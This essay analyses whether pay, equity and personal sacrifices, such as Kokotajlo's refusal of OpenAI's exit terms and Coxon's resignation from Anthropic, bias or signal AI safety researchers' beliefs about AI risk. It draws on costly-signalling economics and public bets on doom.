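By that measure, shares in Anthropic have been exceptionally good pay. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026, a sixfold rise in eleven months. The share price rose less, perhaps fivefold, because each new valuation includes the cash investors have just put in.

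Suppose a safety researcher joined Anthropic in March 2025 and received shares then worth $1 million, vesting over four years. The shares were worth $250,000 a year on top of her salary when she accepted the job, and about $1.25 million a year at the February 2026 price, more than twice what MIRI pays Yudkowsky. Her salary would hardly have changed. People who joined in 2021 or 2022, when the company was worth a tiny fraction of its February 2026 value, may hold far more. Several of the company's founders and early employees came from safety research.

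February's price is already old for a company growing this quickly. Anthropic plans to list on the stock market, but its shares will have no daily price until it does.

Some staff have already been able to sell shares. In 2025 Anthropic offered to buy shares from people who had worked there for at least two years, with a reported limit of $2 million each. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company was planning another employee sale at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025 at a valuation of $500 billion. These sales are occasional, and the companies decide who may take part and how much they may sell. But they have already made some safety researchers rich, so not all of this equity can be treated as speculative.

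Researchers at Google DeepMind receive stock in Alphabet, Google's parent company. This stock is easier to value because they can sell it on the open market once it has vested. It is also much less likely to grow fivefold in a year, since Alphabet was already among the world's largest companies. DeepMind's safety team is mainly in London, where employers don't have to include salaries in job listings, so less is publicly known about its pay than about OpenAI's.

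Company-wide averages can mislead. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock compensation came to about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, which is more than Epoch's estimate of a mid-level researcher's total pay. Both figures may be right, because a few very large grants can pull an average far above what most employees get. An outsider can't tell from either figure how much stock a particular member of the safety staff holds.

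## Whether lower pay is a sacrifice, and whether it answers the charge

A safety researcher who earns $200,000 at a non-profit is giving up $800,000 a year if an AI company would pay her $1 million, but she may be giving up nothing if no AI company would hire her. Even if she turned down a real offer, a critic can still ask what would happen to her job if she now decided that the risk was small.

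### The best job a person could get

The average pay of OpenAI's researchers measures opportunity cost only for people OpenAI would hire. It would probably hire a METR engineer who has trained large models, but probably not a philosopher whose other choice is a temporary lectureship.

Many researchers don't know what they could earn elsewhere, because they have never applied. Suppose a researcher earning $200,000 a year has a one in ten chance of getting a job that pays $1 million. She can apply without resigning, so she would lose little if rejected. By not applying, she gives up on average a tenth of the $800,000 difference, or $80,000 a year. That is 40% of her salary, but a defender who says she sacrifices $800,000 overstates it tenfold.

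It also matters when she made the choice. Someone who joined a safety non-profit in 2016 turned down the salaries of 2016, but not shares in Anthropic, which did not yet exist. Each year she stays, she gives up what companies would pay her that year, provided they still want her skills, and they may not want a former programmer who has spent ten years writing policy papers.

### Lower pay for work people prefer

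People often accept less money for work they like better. Economists call these differences in pay compensating differentials. A warehouse usually has to pay more for a night shift than for the same work by day, and an employer with interesting work can pay less for it. Suppose one laboratory offers a scientist $100,000 a year to work on whatever its managers choose, while another offers $80,000 and lets her choose for herself. If that freedom is worth $30,000 a year to her, she takes the $80,000 job and is $10,000 a year better off by her own reckoning, despite the lower pay.

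Ordinary pay records tend to hide such differentials, because the ablest people often get both more money and more freedom. Stern (1999), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers that the same scientist had received at the same time, so differences in ability can't explain why one offer paid more than another. He surveyed biologists with doctorates who were looking for permanent research jobs, most of them finishing postdocs. After he excluded people with only one offer and jobs that involved no research, his sample had 66 biologists with 166 offers, at an average salary of a little over $60,000.

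When Stern compared job offers without accounting for who had received them, jobs that let scientists publish their results paid about 3% more, a difference that could easily have been chance. When he compared offers to the same person, those jobs paid about 25% less. Jobs that let a biologist continue her earlier research or rewarded her for publishing also tended to pay less. Only 16 of the 53 people who ranked their offers gave the best-paid one the top rank for freedom to choose projects.

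The sample was small, and more than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, so the 25% figure depends heavily on the few that didn't. The discount shrank and became statistically doubtful when he left out university jobs. The journal version, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), still came to the same conclusion. In *Scientific workforce*, lecture notes for MIT economics students, Williams (2015) puts the journal version's estimate of the discount at about 20%.

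Williams adds that the young biologists may have accepted lower salaries to earn more later, rather than for pleasure, because publications show later employers how good a scientist is. Stern adjusted part of his analysis for how the biologists ranked each job's effect on their careers, but Williams thinks the published paper doesn't rule this explanation out. Similarly, an AI safety researcher who spends two years at a non-profit, publishes some well-known papers and then joins an AI company that gives her a large grant of shares may have postponed her pay without giving any up.

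Non-profit safety researchers usually have the freedoms that Stern's biologists valued. If they value those freedoms about as much as the biologists did, they would accept a 25% discount on the roughly $1 million that a mid-level OpenAI researcher gets, which would leave $750,000. The middle of METR's advertised range is about $394,000, so the freedoms would explain roughly two fifths of the gap. Something else has to explain the rest, such as a sense of mission, a dislike of helping to build the systems, or the lack of an offer from OpenAI.

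Hu and Hirsh (2017), in *Accepting Lower Salaries for Meaningful Work*, tried to measure how much pay people would give up for meaningful work. They asked 245 Americans to name one job they could do that they would find meaningful, one that they wouldn't, and the lowest salary they would accept for each. The averages were $32,666 for the meaningful job and $52,498 for the meaningless one. Each person's minimum was, on average, 32% lower for the meaningful job. Of the jobs that someone called meaningful, 44% were called meaningless by someone else.

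People might have expected jobs like teaching or writing to pay less, so Hu and Hirsh ran an experiment with fixed job descriptions. Each of 303 people read about work as a lawyer, a primary-school teacher or a delivery driver, and some first wrote about how the job could give them a sense of purpose. Those who did this for the lawyer's job would accept $51,444, 21% less than the $65,039 accepted by those who didn't. The exercise made no detectable difference for the teacher's or the driver's job. Hu and Hirsh suggest that people may start trading money for meaning only once their income is high enough. That would fit AI researchers well, but Hu and Hirsh's first study found no such pattern.

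They also looked at international surveys of about 37,000 full-time workers, taken in 2005 and 2015. People who found their work interesting and useful were more likely to say they would refuse a job elsewhere with "quite a bit more pay". Another survey of 430 American employees found the same. In all these surveys, people were only saying what they would do, and few of them had a better offer when they answered.

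Other research suggests that people usually choose money over meaning when they have to pick one. *Choosing money over meaningful work* reports eight studies with 4,177 participants in all. Participants rated both meaning and salary as very important when they judged them separately, but they consistently preferred a well-paid job with little meaning to a badly paid one with a lot. They expected a higher salary to make their lives outside work happier and more meaningful. Ward, who worked on the studies, told Gies College of Business (2023) that this preference may explain why so many people want meaningful work and so few have it.

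These findings are compatible if people will accept a moderate pay cut for meaning but refuse a large one. Hu and Hirsh regard 32% as an upper limit on what people will generally give up, because the figure comes from comparing the most and least meaningful jobs a person can think of. A researcher who takes $394,000 when she could have had $1 million has accepted a cut of about 60%, well beyond that limit. But she can still live very comfortably, while someone who takes a 60% cut from $50,000 is left with $20,000, so the researcher may find a cut that large easier to bear.

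Part of a pay gap can also come from reluctance to ask for more. Reynolds (2023), in *Framing jobs as for the greater good suppresses pay demands*, describes research in which candidates held back from asking for higher pay when the employer seemed to benefit society, partly because they assumed the employer would disapprove. A safety researcher who accepted a charity's first offer for that reason might have got $30,000 more by asking, so that part of her pay gap doesn't measure how much she values the work.

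Low pay in AI safety is less remarkable if researchers accept it in exchange for work they find rewarding, which economists call a compensating differential. But that doesn't make their beliefs about AI irrelevant. A biologist can enjoy publishing whatever she believes about cells, while many safety researchers find their work meaningful because they think AI is dangerous, so their willingness to accept less pay depends on that belief. If they stopped believing it, they would stand to lose that sense of meaning as well as a salary.

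### What a researcher could lose by changing her mind

Opportunity cost compares the job a person took with one she turned down. The incentive charge is about how her pay or standing in her current job would change if she stated a higher or lower estimate of the risk. This is her incentive gradient, and it can be steep or flat regardless of what she turned down.

Suppose a researcher refused $900,000 a year from an AI company to take a $200,000 post at a safety organisation, giving up $700,000 a year. Five years later she begins to think that the risk is small, and she may lose the $200,000 if she says so. Having refused the larger salary does not protect her from that loss. How much she would lose overall depends on what she could earn next, as in these assumed cases.

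| What happens after she announces that the risk is small | Her yearly pay | Change |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation keeps her | $200,000 | None |
| She loses the post, and the AI company still wants her | $900,000 | +$700,000 |
| She loses the post and takes an ordinary software job | $130,000 | −$70,000 |
| She loses the post and finds no work for a year | $0 | −$200,000 |

If the AI company still wants her, she has no financial reason to fear changing her mind. She doesn't need to be certain of that job. Suppose that after losing her post she would get either the $900,000 job or the $130,000 one. She would break even on average with a 9% chance of the better job, because 9% of the $770,000 difference is about the $70,000 she would otherwise lose. People usually dislike risking a secure income, so she would probably need a higher chance. If every doubling of her pay is worth the same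 to her, she would need about 22%.

The opportunity-cost reply helps explain why someone maintains a belief only when it concerns jobs she could still get. If she has a good alternative now, she would lose less by changing her mind. A job she refused five years ago and could not get today may add to her sacrifice, but it doesn't affect what she would lose.

A large sacrifice can even count against the defender. If she really had both offers and chose the smaller one, she must have thought the safety job was worth at least $700,000 a year to her in other ways. She would then feel worse off if she were pushed into the $900,000 job, and the more money she gave up for the safety job, the more she has shown that she wants to keep it.

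The defender can answer that she valued the post because she believed in the danger. If she stopped believing in it, she would stop minding the move and might be glad of the money. That is probably true of someone who has already changed her mind. But motivated reasoning happens earlier, while she is deciding which reassuring studies to scrutinize again, and at that stage she still wants the job.

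The gradient varies a lot between employers. A METR researcher who puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% can test AI systems as well as a colleague who puts it at 20%. A tenured professor could announce a much lower estimate and keep her salary, though she might lose some grants. At MIRI the estimate matters more than it did before the organization turned to warning the public, because someone who had come to think the danger was tiny could not honestly do that work. MIRI (2025) sought $6 million for the work in a fundraising appeal, with a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to match the first $1.6 million.

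The financial pressure on belief probably also varies within one job. Hardly any safety organisation would dismiss a researcher for lowering her estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but many would have trouble finding a role for her if she lowered it to 0.1%. If so, pay gives her a reason not to abandon the belief but very little reason to say 20% instead of 10%. It would then be more plausible that money keeps people worried than that it has doubled their estimates.

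### The argument over MIRI's salaries

In January and February 2026, commenters under the forum copy of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argued over most of these points as they applied to a few particular people. Bouchard answered Laing's distrust of the Mechanize founders by applying the same logic to MIRI. It paid Yudkowsky about $600,000 a year and Soares about $235,000, and she wrote that if they announced that the risk of extinction was extremely low, "in all likelihood that money would dry up". She thought they might be in a worse position than the Mechanize founders, who could use their technical skills in a safety job, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares had experience that was no use in any other work.

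Bouchard argues that Yudkowsky and Soares would lose their pay if they lowered their estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe, and that they couldn't replace that income.

Thomas Kwa, a former MIRI intern, disputed both parts. He wrote that $235,000 was not much for the AI industry, since he had earned nearly that as "basically an unproductive intern". He said that OpenAI and METR paid more, and he thought $600,000 was reasonable for someone with twenty years' experience. He also thought that MIRI's skills would transfer to other risks from AI, which companies and governments want to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares, he thought, could plausibly do mathematical research on either safety or capabilities.

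Another commenter, Ben Stevenson, objected that $235,000 and $600,000 are a great deal of money. They are, compared with what most people earn. But as a commenter called Larks replied, the argument was about what these two men could earn elsewhere, which median earnings don't measure.

David T objected, more damagingly, that the opportunity cost exists only for people with a good chance of getting a comparable job at an AI company or a very senior one outside AI. He accepted that this was true of Soares but saw no reason to assume it of everyone at MIRI. He also used Kwa's own example against him. Very few organisations can pay an unproductive intern at a rate above $200,000 a year, so an intern paid that much is not obviously making a sacrifice.

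The evidence on Soares, a former software engineer, favours Kwa. The commenter RobertM thought Soares could return to the industry after a few weeks of study. Nobody produced comparable evidence about Yudkowsky. RobertM thought Yudkowsky could earn far more as a writer, and Barnett, who was on the other side of the larger dispute, guessed that he could find $600,000 a year outside AI risk if he looked moderately hard. Guy Raveh doubted that any of Yudkowsky's or Soares's work at MIRI was transferable. None of them cited an actual offer. Yudkowsky has a large audience and a bestselling book, so he would probably not be poor outside the field, but much of that audience follows him for his views on AI.

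David T also thought that the important difference in pay was between people with strong views on AI and people with equally strong views on malaria or factory farming. Nick K. agreed that the money comes from being central to the debate about AI, but argued that pessimists earn less within that debate. Both can be right, in which case pay gives people a reason to think that AI matters enormously, as Yudkowsky and Barnett both do, but less reason to think that it will end badly.

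Kwa also replied that if Yudkowsky decided extinction was unlikely, he could turn to a finer problem, such as making sure that AI systems still respect human rights in a million years. Kwa expected donors who shared his outlook to keep giving, and thought donations might even rise because MIRI would be closer to mainstream opinion. This is a guess about people who have never faced the choice, and it fits the old MIRI, which did technical research, better than the present one. We can't tell from the fall in MIRI's donations after 2021 whether he was right, because 2021 was an exceptional year and the 2025 appeal was MIRI's first fundraiser in six years.

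It is disputed whether money pushes estimates of AI risk upward, because moderate estimates may attract more of it than extreme ones. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky wrote that before ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy's grants had followed the view that human-level AI was about 30 years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10%. He recalled its staff telling him that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted funding. A researcher whose centre Open Philanthropy had funded agreed that those were roughly its beliefs around 2020, but doubted that they made much difference to its technical grants. He remembered asking one of its staff for an opinion and getting no answer, because the funder didn't want its grantees to copy its views. AI companies may also prefer a safety researcher who puts the risk at 10% to one who puts it at 95% and wants the company closed.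 If Yudkowsky is right, money would encourage very worried people to lower their estimates as well as encouraging unworried people to raise theirs.

### A gift meant to leave Yudkowsky free

Michael Dickens joined the same argument and offered an explanation of the $600,000. He believed that a donor had asked for it so that Yudkowsky could say AI risk was no great problem and shut MIRI down without getting into financial difficulty. Four days later Dickens corrected himself, because Yudkowsky had explained that the gift was separate from his salary.

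Yudkowsky understood the cryptocurrency gift as partly meant to give him savings to fall back on after years of modest pay. No public document seems to confirm this, and he didn't name the donor.

The correction matters because a salary that stops when a person changes his mind gives him a reason not to change it. A bigger salary gives him a bigger reason, except to the extent that he saves it. A gift he has already received is his whatever he says next. The gift would therefore have weakened his incentive to keep his view, while the rise in his salary to about $600,000 strengthened it.

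Dickens estimated that the donor's plan would cost about $1 million, but he was thinking of the salary at the time, so the figure may be wrong. If it is right, the gift equals about twenty months of Yudkowsky's 2024 pay, or five years at $200,000. That would make a real difference to a man who in 2011 was spending all he earned. But it would do nothing about his standing, which depends on his views at least as much as his salary does.

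Another commenter, Vasco Grilo, thought that anyone as worried as Yudkowsky should spend what he didn't need on reducing the risk. Dickens answered that this would be unfair to a donor who had wanted Yudkowsky to keep the money. One would expect a sincere believer to do what Grilo suggested, but that would have defeated the purpose of the gift, since Yudkowsky would have been as dependent on MIRI's donors as before.

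Yudkowsky also argued that he had kept his job through both of his changes to MIRI's mission, so he expected to keep it through a third. This does suggest that his supporters are more flexible than Bouchard assumed. But both changes were towards greater alarm, and nobody knows how his supporters would respond to news that the danger was small.

Few researchers will receive such a gift, but an employer could offer something similar by promising a year's pay to anyone who resigned after publicly concluding that the danger was small. If one employee in fifty claimed it each year, these payments would add 2% to the payroll. A few people might lower their estimates to collect the money, so the employer would have to keep the payment small enough to avoid creating a bias in the other direction.

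## Giving up money as evidence of sincerity

Accepting a salary below what an AI company would pay is weak evidence of what someone believes, because outsiders seldom know whether that person had a better offer or how much they enjoy the work. But a few people who warn about AI have given up a specific sum that they owned or were about to own. Whether that should convince outsiders depends on what someone faking concern would have lost and gained by doing the same.

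### When a sacrifice is informative

The economist Michael Spence set out the standard account in "Job Market Signaling" (1973). In his example, able workers are worth 2 to an employer and less able workers are worth 1, but the employer can't tell them apart. Education teaches them nothing useful. Each year of it costs a less able worker 1, but costs an able worker only 0.5 because she finds studying easier. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. A less able worker would have to spend 1.5 to earn an extra 1, so he doesn't study. An able worker spends 0.75 to earn an extra 1, so she does, and the employer can recognise her by her diploma. If the employer asked for half a year, everyone would study, and if it asked for three years, nobody would, so in either case it still couldn't tell the workers apart.

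A costly signal is an act that is informative because it would not be worth its price to someone who did not mean it. To apply this to a belief, let c be the price of the act, and let b be what anyone would gain by being believed, such as fame or a new job. Let s be the extra value of the act to a sincere person, who may want to be free to warn people. The act separates sincere people from pretenders when

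b < c < b + s.

Suppose the act costs $1.7 million and the publicity is worth $500,000. Someone faking concern won't do it, but a sincere person will if speaking freely is worth more to her than the remaining $1.2 million. If the publicity were worth $2 million, both would do it, and an onlooker couldn't tell them apart.

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich made a related argument in 2009 about how people learn from one another. Because people can profess beliefs they don't hold, Henrich proposed that learners give extra weight to credibility-enhancing displays, actions a person would be unlikely to take without the belief. Someone who eats a wild mushroom is more convincing about its safety than someone who only recommends it. Eating it is no sacrifice if she is sure it is safe, but it is evidence of her belief because someone with doubts would be afraid to do it. Henrich used the idea to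 explain how martyrdom, fasting and vows of poverty help religions win converts, whether or not the religion is true.

### Kokotajlo's refusal to sign

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress and resigned in April 2024. OpenAI's exit agreement barred former staff from ever criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, according to a report by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Kokotajlo refused. His vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times article reprinted by the NZ Herald. He has said it was about 85% of his family's net worth, which implies that losing it would have left them with about $300,000.

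He told colleagues that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human ability. He put the chance that advanced AI would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%.

By refusing to sign, he kept the right to criticise OpenAI, though he still had to protect its confidential information. He also became well known, but he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had expected only a small news story and some praise from people in AI safety. He and his wife had also considered signing, criticising the company anyway and trusting it not to sue, a cheaper plan that an insincere person would probably have chosen.

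The story caused an uproar, and many OpenAI employees took his side. The company then said that it had never taken back vested equity and never would. It promised to drop the clause from its standard papers and to release former employees from their agreements. Kokotajlo therefore appears to have kept his equity. That doesn't much weaken his refusal as evidence of sincerity, because he says he expected to lose the equity when he refused.

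He gave Patel two reasons why the money mattered less than it might seem. His family was not poor, so losing the money would hardly have changed how they lived. He also thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and had asked himself what he would rather have when that was over. The first reason makes his sacrifice smaller, but the second makes it better evidence of sincerity because, as with the woman who eats the mushroom, the equity was worth less to him only if he believed his own forecast.

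Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had turned down a similar offer slightly earlier. He had worked there for less than a year and none of his equity had vested, but Kokotajlo understood that OpenAI had offered to let some of it vest if he signed. Kokotajlo believed Aschenbrenner had lost that money, but neither Kokotajlo nor Patel was certain.

In both cases OpenAI was offering money for silence about its faults. That money gave these men no reason to sound more alarmed, so a critic who thinks they were paid to worry has to identify a different source of payment.

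### Hinton and Coxon

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google in 2023 at 75. He wrote on Twitter that he had left to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted very responsibly. He has since estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity within three decades.

Nobody has published how much money Geoffrey Hinton gave up by leaving Google. He had worked there for ten years, since it bought his small company for a reported $44 million, which he shared with two students. He had also said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. A rich man near retirement loses little money by leaving, so the financial sacrifice is weak evidence of his sincerity. The better evidence is that he had little to gain. He was already famous for the technology he was warning about, and he said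 that part of him now regretted his life's work.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is more informative because of its timing. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked there for four months and that employees' equity starts to vest at six. The size of the first instalment, which he missed by two months, isn't public, but if Anthropic had promised him equity worth $4 million, vesting evenly over four years, he would have received $500,000 of it at six months.

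Coxon still owns equity in OpenAI, where he used to work, and he may well be rich at 27 given the size of that company's stock awards. He said the financial cost barely affected his decision, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*.

He pointed out to Mills that he could no longer profit by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He does own equity in OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, so he could profit by harming Anthropic. But he accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and a government that acted on his warning would probably reduce the value of his OpenAI equity too.

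He gained an enormous audience, and forfeiting the equity made his story a better one, so b, as used above, may have been large. But he could have waited until November, kept the equity and still had most of that audience. Leaving in September therefore suggests that he found staying hard to bear or thought the warning urgent. He had moved from training models to safety research only a week before he resigned, which is consistent with his trying to find a way to stay.

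Coxon also claimed that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone. His sacrifice is no evidence of what his colleagues think, but some of them have stated their own views. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI put it at 70%. Both spoke while still employed, so at least some worried staff can voice their concern without resigning.

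### A letter that the employers endorsed

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of the leading AI companies. They warned of a real risk that AI development could outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

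Most people gave up very little by signing the letter, though the number of signatures is impressive. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved on the day of its release has 1,134 signatures, and the total soon passed 1,200. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it, so an Anthropic employee who signed publicly was agreeing with her boss. Of the 1,134 signers, 267 withheld their names from the public list.

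Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes a count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed the letter, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Anthropic's share may be the highest because its employees are the most worried, or because they had the least to fear from signing.

The 62 signers from Meta probably took a greater risk. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta engineers who signed under their own names were contradicting the man who controls the company, although its chief scientist also signed.

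A slower industry might be worth less, but one signature hardly changes the outcome, so signers with equity risked little money by signing. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of equity that would lose a fifth of its value if the letter succeeded, and her signature raises the chance of success by one in 100,000. Her expected loss is $4. Some critics also think that large companies want safety rules because the rules would keep out smaller competitors. If so, her equity might gain value.

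The letter is still useful evidence that worry about losing control of AI is common among people who build it. It is much weaker evidence of how worried they are, because its organisers chose wording that people with very different estimates of the risk could accept.

### Betting on the end of the world

A bet seems to test belief more exactly than a resignation does, because the odds are numbers, but nobody can collect after the end of the world. *Betting on bad futures* explains a solution that the economist Garett Jones suggested in 2012. The person who expects the catastrophe gets paid at once, and pays back a larger sum if the world survives.

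Bryan Caplan, an economist who thinks the fear of AI is fanciful, made such a bet with Yudkowsky (Caplan 2017). Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still walking on the Earth's surface then.

These terms may not show how likely Yudkowsky thought the end of the world was. If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to him as a dollar in 2017, taking $100 and risking a debt of $200 makes sense only if he thinks he has at least an even chance of escaping the debt. But the economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's post how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation.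 If Yudkowsky wanted to borrow, he should have compared that rate with a bank's, and his estimate of the danger would not have affected the comparison.

The same is true of Caplan, because any other investment would also be worthless to him if everyone died. He wrote that he saw the deal mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

Yudkowsky warned readers not to infer too much from the bet, which he said did not necessarily represent a strong view about the odds. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had never lost one in public, and he joked that he was using Caplan's winning streak to save the world. The sum was also less than a tenth of 1% of his yearly pay, so the bet is close to worthless as a costly signal.

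*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) announces a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colburn $250, and Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives. Doubling in less than four years amounts to an interest rate of more than 19% a year. That is an expensive way to borrow, so Colburn was presumably paying to make a public statement. Colburn has also made a larger bet of this kind, for €10,000, which is better evidence that he is sincere.

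Caplan added that he had never met a "doomer" who was borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years, as he thought a sincere one would. This is a fair challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but it has much less force against someone who puts the chance at 20%. If she borrowed $100,000 for four years at 5% above inflation, she would have an 80% chance of owing about $122,000, so her expected repayment would be about $97,000, slightly less than she borrowed. But she would probably have to repay the loan, and she may not want to be poor if the world survives. She might also prefer to spend what she has on reducing the danger.

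A bet that both sides would live to collect can show what they believe more clearly than any bet on extinction. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records that in August 2026 three people, including the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, staked $60,000 on an economic boom caused by AI, and two opponents staked $240,000 against it. MacAskill's side wins if American output per person, after inflation, grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. At these stakes, his side breaks even on average if the probability of winning is 20%, so its members presumably think the chance is higher than that and their opponents think it is lower.

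### Whether fear for one's own life could be enough

Most safety researchers have never forfeited a block of equity or made a public bet. People say these researchers sacrifice by accepting years of lower pay, and a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum tried to calculate whether a selfish person would make the same sacrifice to stay alive.

The calculation uses the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death. If people pay $650 on average to remove a risk of one in 10,000, the value is $6.5 million, which is the figure the post uses. The researcher in the example believes there is a 20% chance of catastrophe, so eliminating that risk would be worth $1.3 million to her. She thinks there is a 5% chance that her work will lower the risk by five percentage points. Her expected gain in safety is therefore worth 0.05 × 0.05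 × $6.5 million, or $16,250.

The post compares this with five years of lost income. A graduate student who earns $35,000 a year but could earn $123,000 as a software engineer gives up $88,000 a year, or $440,000 over five years, which is 27 times the gain. The comparison would look quite different for a researcher on METR's current pay.

Concern for other people could account for the difference. The post assumes that she cares a tenth as much about each of 150 acquaintances as about herself, which adds $243,750. It also allows that someone with a high income may value her own life at five times the usual figure.

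| What the researcher values | Expected gain from her work | Share of the $440,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own life at $6.5 million | $16,250 | 4% |
| Her own life at five times that value | $81,250 | 18% |
| Her own life at $6.5 million, and 150 others at a tenth of it | $260,000 | 59% |
| The same 151 lives, each at five times the value | $1.3 million | 295% |

A small amount of concern for strangers would also be enough. If she gave each of the world's eight billion other people about three billionths of the weight she gives herself, their safety would make up the difference.

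However, the assumption about her influence is very generous. Roughly 1,100 people worked in AI safety in 2025. If each reduced the risk by an expected 0.25 percentage points, the total reduction would be 275 points, but the whole risk is only 20 points. If together they removed the entire risk, the average share would be about 0.018 points, worth about $1,200 to a selfish researcher.

A higher estimate of the danger wouldn't close the gap by itself, because the $16,250 depends on how much her work lowers the risk, not on the 20%. To justify the lost income by her own safety alone, she would have to expect her work to lower the risk by almost seven percentage points, about a third of the total. Hardly anyone could reasonably expect that, though someone with an inflated sense of her own importance might.

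So a researcher who really gives up $440,000 must care about other people, overrate her influence or get something else from the work, such as a doctorate, admiration or problems she enjoys. Only the first two explanations require her to think the danger is real. Lower pay is therefore a much less reliable sign of sincerity than Kokotajlo's refusal to sign a contract, which can't be explained by interest in the work.

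### Which claims a costly act refutes

A large sacrifice is strong evidence that the person who made it was not lying. Suppose that 5% of sincerely worried employees would refuse OpenAI's exit terms and only 0.1% of pretenders would. A sincere person is then 50 times as likely to refuse, so an onlooker who was 50% confident that Kokotajlo meant what he said should become about 98% confident after his refusal. On the same assumptions, an employee's decision to sign should lower the onlooker's confidence in that employee's sincerity only from 50% to 49%, because most sincere people would sign too. Several of Kokotajlo's friends signed without reading all the pages.

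The evidence against lying is nearly as good for Coxon, though the sum he lost is unknown, and weaker for Hinton. For the people who signed the employees' letter it is slight, because they gave up so little by signing. None of this evidence applies to colleagues who made no comparable choice. Journalists also write about people who give up a fortune far more often than about the many who keep theirs.

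Giving up pay can also count against the charge that pay maintains a person's belief, but only for the pay given up and only at that time. OpenAI's money was not keeping Kokotajlo worried in 2024. He now leads the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that publishes forecasts about AI and relies on donations, so he has a new reason not to change his mind. His refusal also can't settle how his belief began, since he had worked for an AI safety organisation before he joined OpenAI.

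Giving up money does little to rebut the charge that people inflate the risk. Somebody who puts the risk at 10% may give up as much as somebody who puts it at 70%, if she cares more about other people or expects her warning to have more effect. Both may have reached their estimates through motivated reasoning and still be sincere, as members of many mistaken movements have been.

As for the charge about spread, a sacrifice can help a belief reach more people without adding evidence for it. According to Henrich's theory, people will find a warning more persuasive when the speaker has given something up to make it. An organisation that wanted to publicise the danger would therefore benefit from promoting people like Coxon, even if they were all sincere.

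## Why a sincere belief can still be wrong

Under the figures assumed for OpenAI's exit terms, someone undecided about whether Kokotajlo was sincere should have become about 98% sure that he was when he refused to sign. But his refusal may not change their estimate of the danger from AI at all, because that depends on how much more likely he was to refuse if the danger is real than if it isn't.

### From sincerity to truth

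Suppose the onlooker already accepts that an employee is sincere. If AI is dangerous, she refuses with a probability of 5%, the figure assumed earlier for sincerely worried employees. If AI is safe and she is mistaken, she is just as worried and just as stubborn, so the probability is still 5%. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the refusal gives the onlooker no reason to change his estimate of the danger. With R for the refusal, the condition is

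P(R | sincere, danger real) = P(R | sincere, danger not real).

Her belief may still be some evidence that the danger is real. Suppose that 40% of employees would be sincerely worried if it were real and 20% if it weren't, and that a worried employee has a 5% chance of refusing and anyone else 0.1%. The chance that a randomly chosen employee refuses is then 2.06% if the danger is real (0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 0.1%) and 1.08% if it isn't. A refusal is about 1.9 times as likely if the danger is real, so someone who gave the danger a 10% chance of being real should raise that to about 17% after seeing one.

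If he had read her mind and found her sincerely worried, the ratio would have been 2 and he would have moved to 18%. Under the condition above, no sacrifice, however large, can move him past 18%. Andreessen granted that many believers would pass a polygraph, so he should learn almost nothing from watching one of them give up a fortune.

### Five dollars before Judgement Day

Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in Oakland, California, announced that Judgement Day would fall on 21 May 2011. He calculated the date from the Bible by counting 7,000 years from Noah's flood, which he placed in 4990 BC. His network, Family Radio, advertised the date on billboards across the United States. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker in New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements of his own.

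In *The economics of faith* (2016), Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues describe an experiment with Camping's followers shortly before the date. They started from the idea of a "demand for beliefs", which follows Pascal's argument that believing in God is worthwhile because the reward is infinite if he exists. On that view, a person might hold a belief for what it brings her, and hold it less firmly as it becomes more expensive. The economists therefore put a price on the followers' belief.

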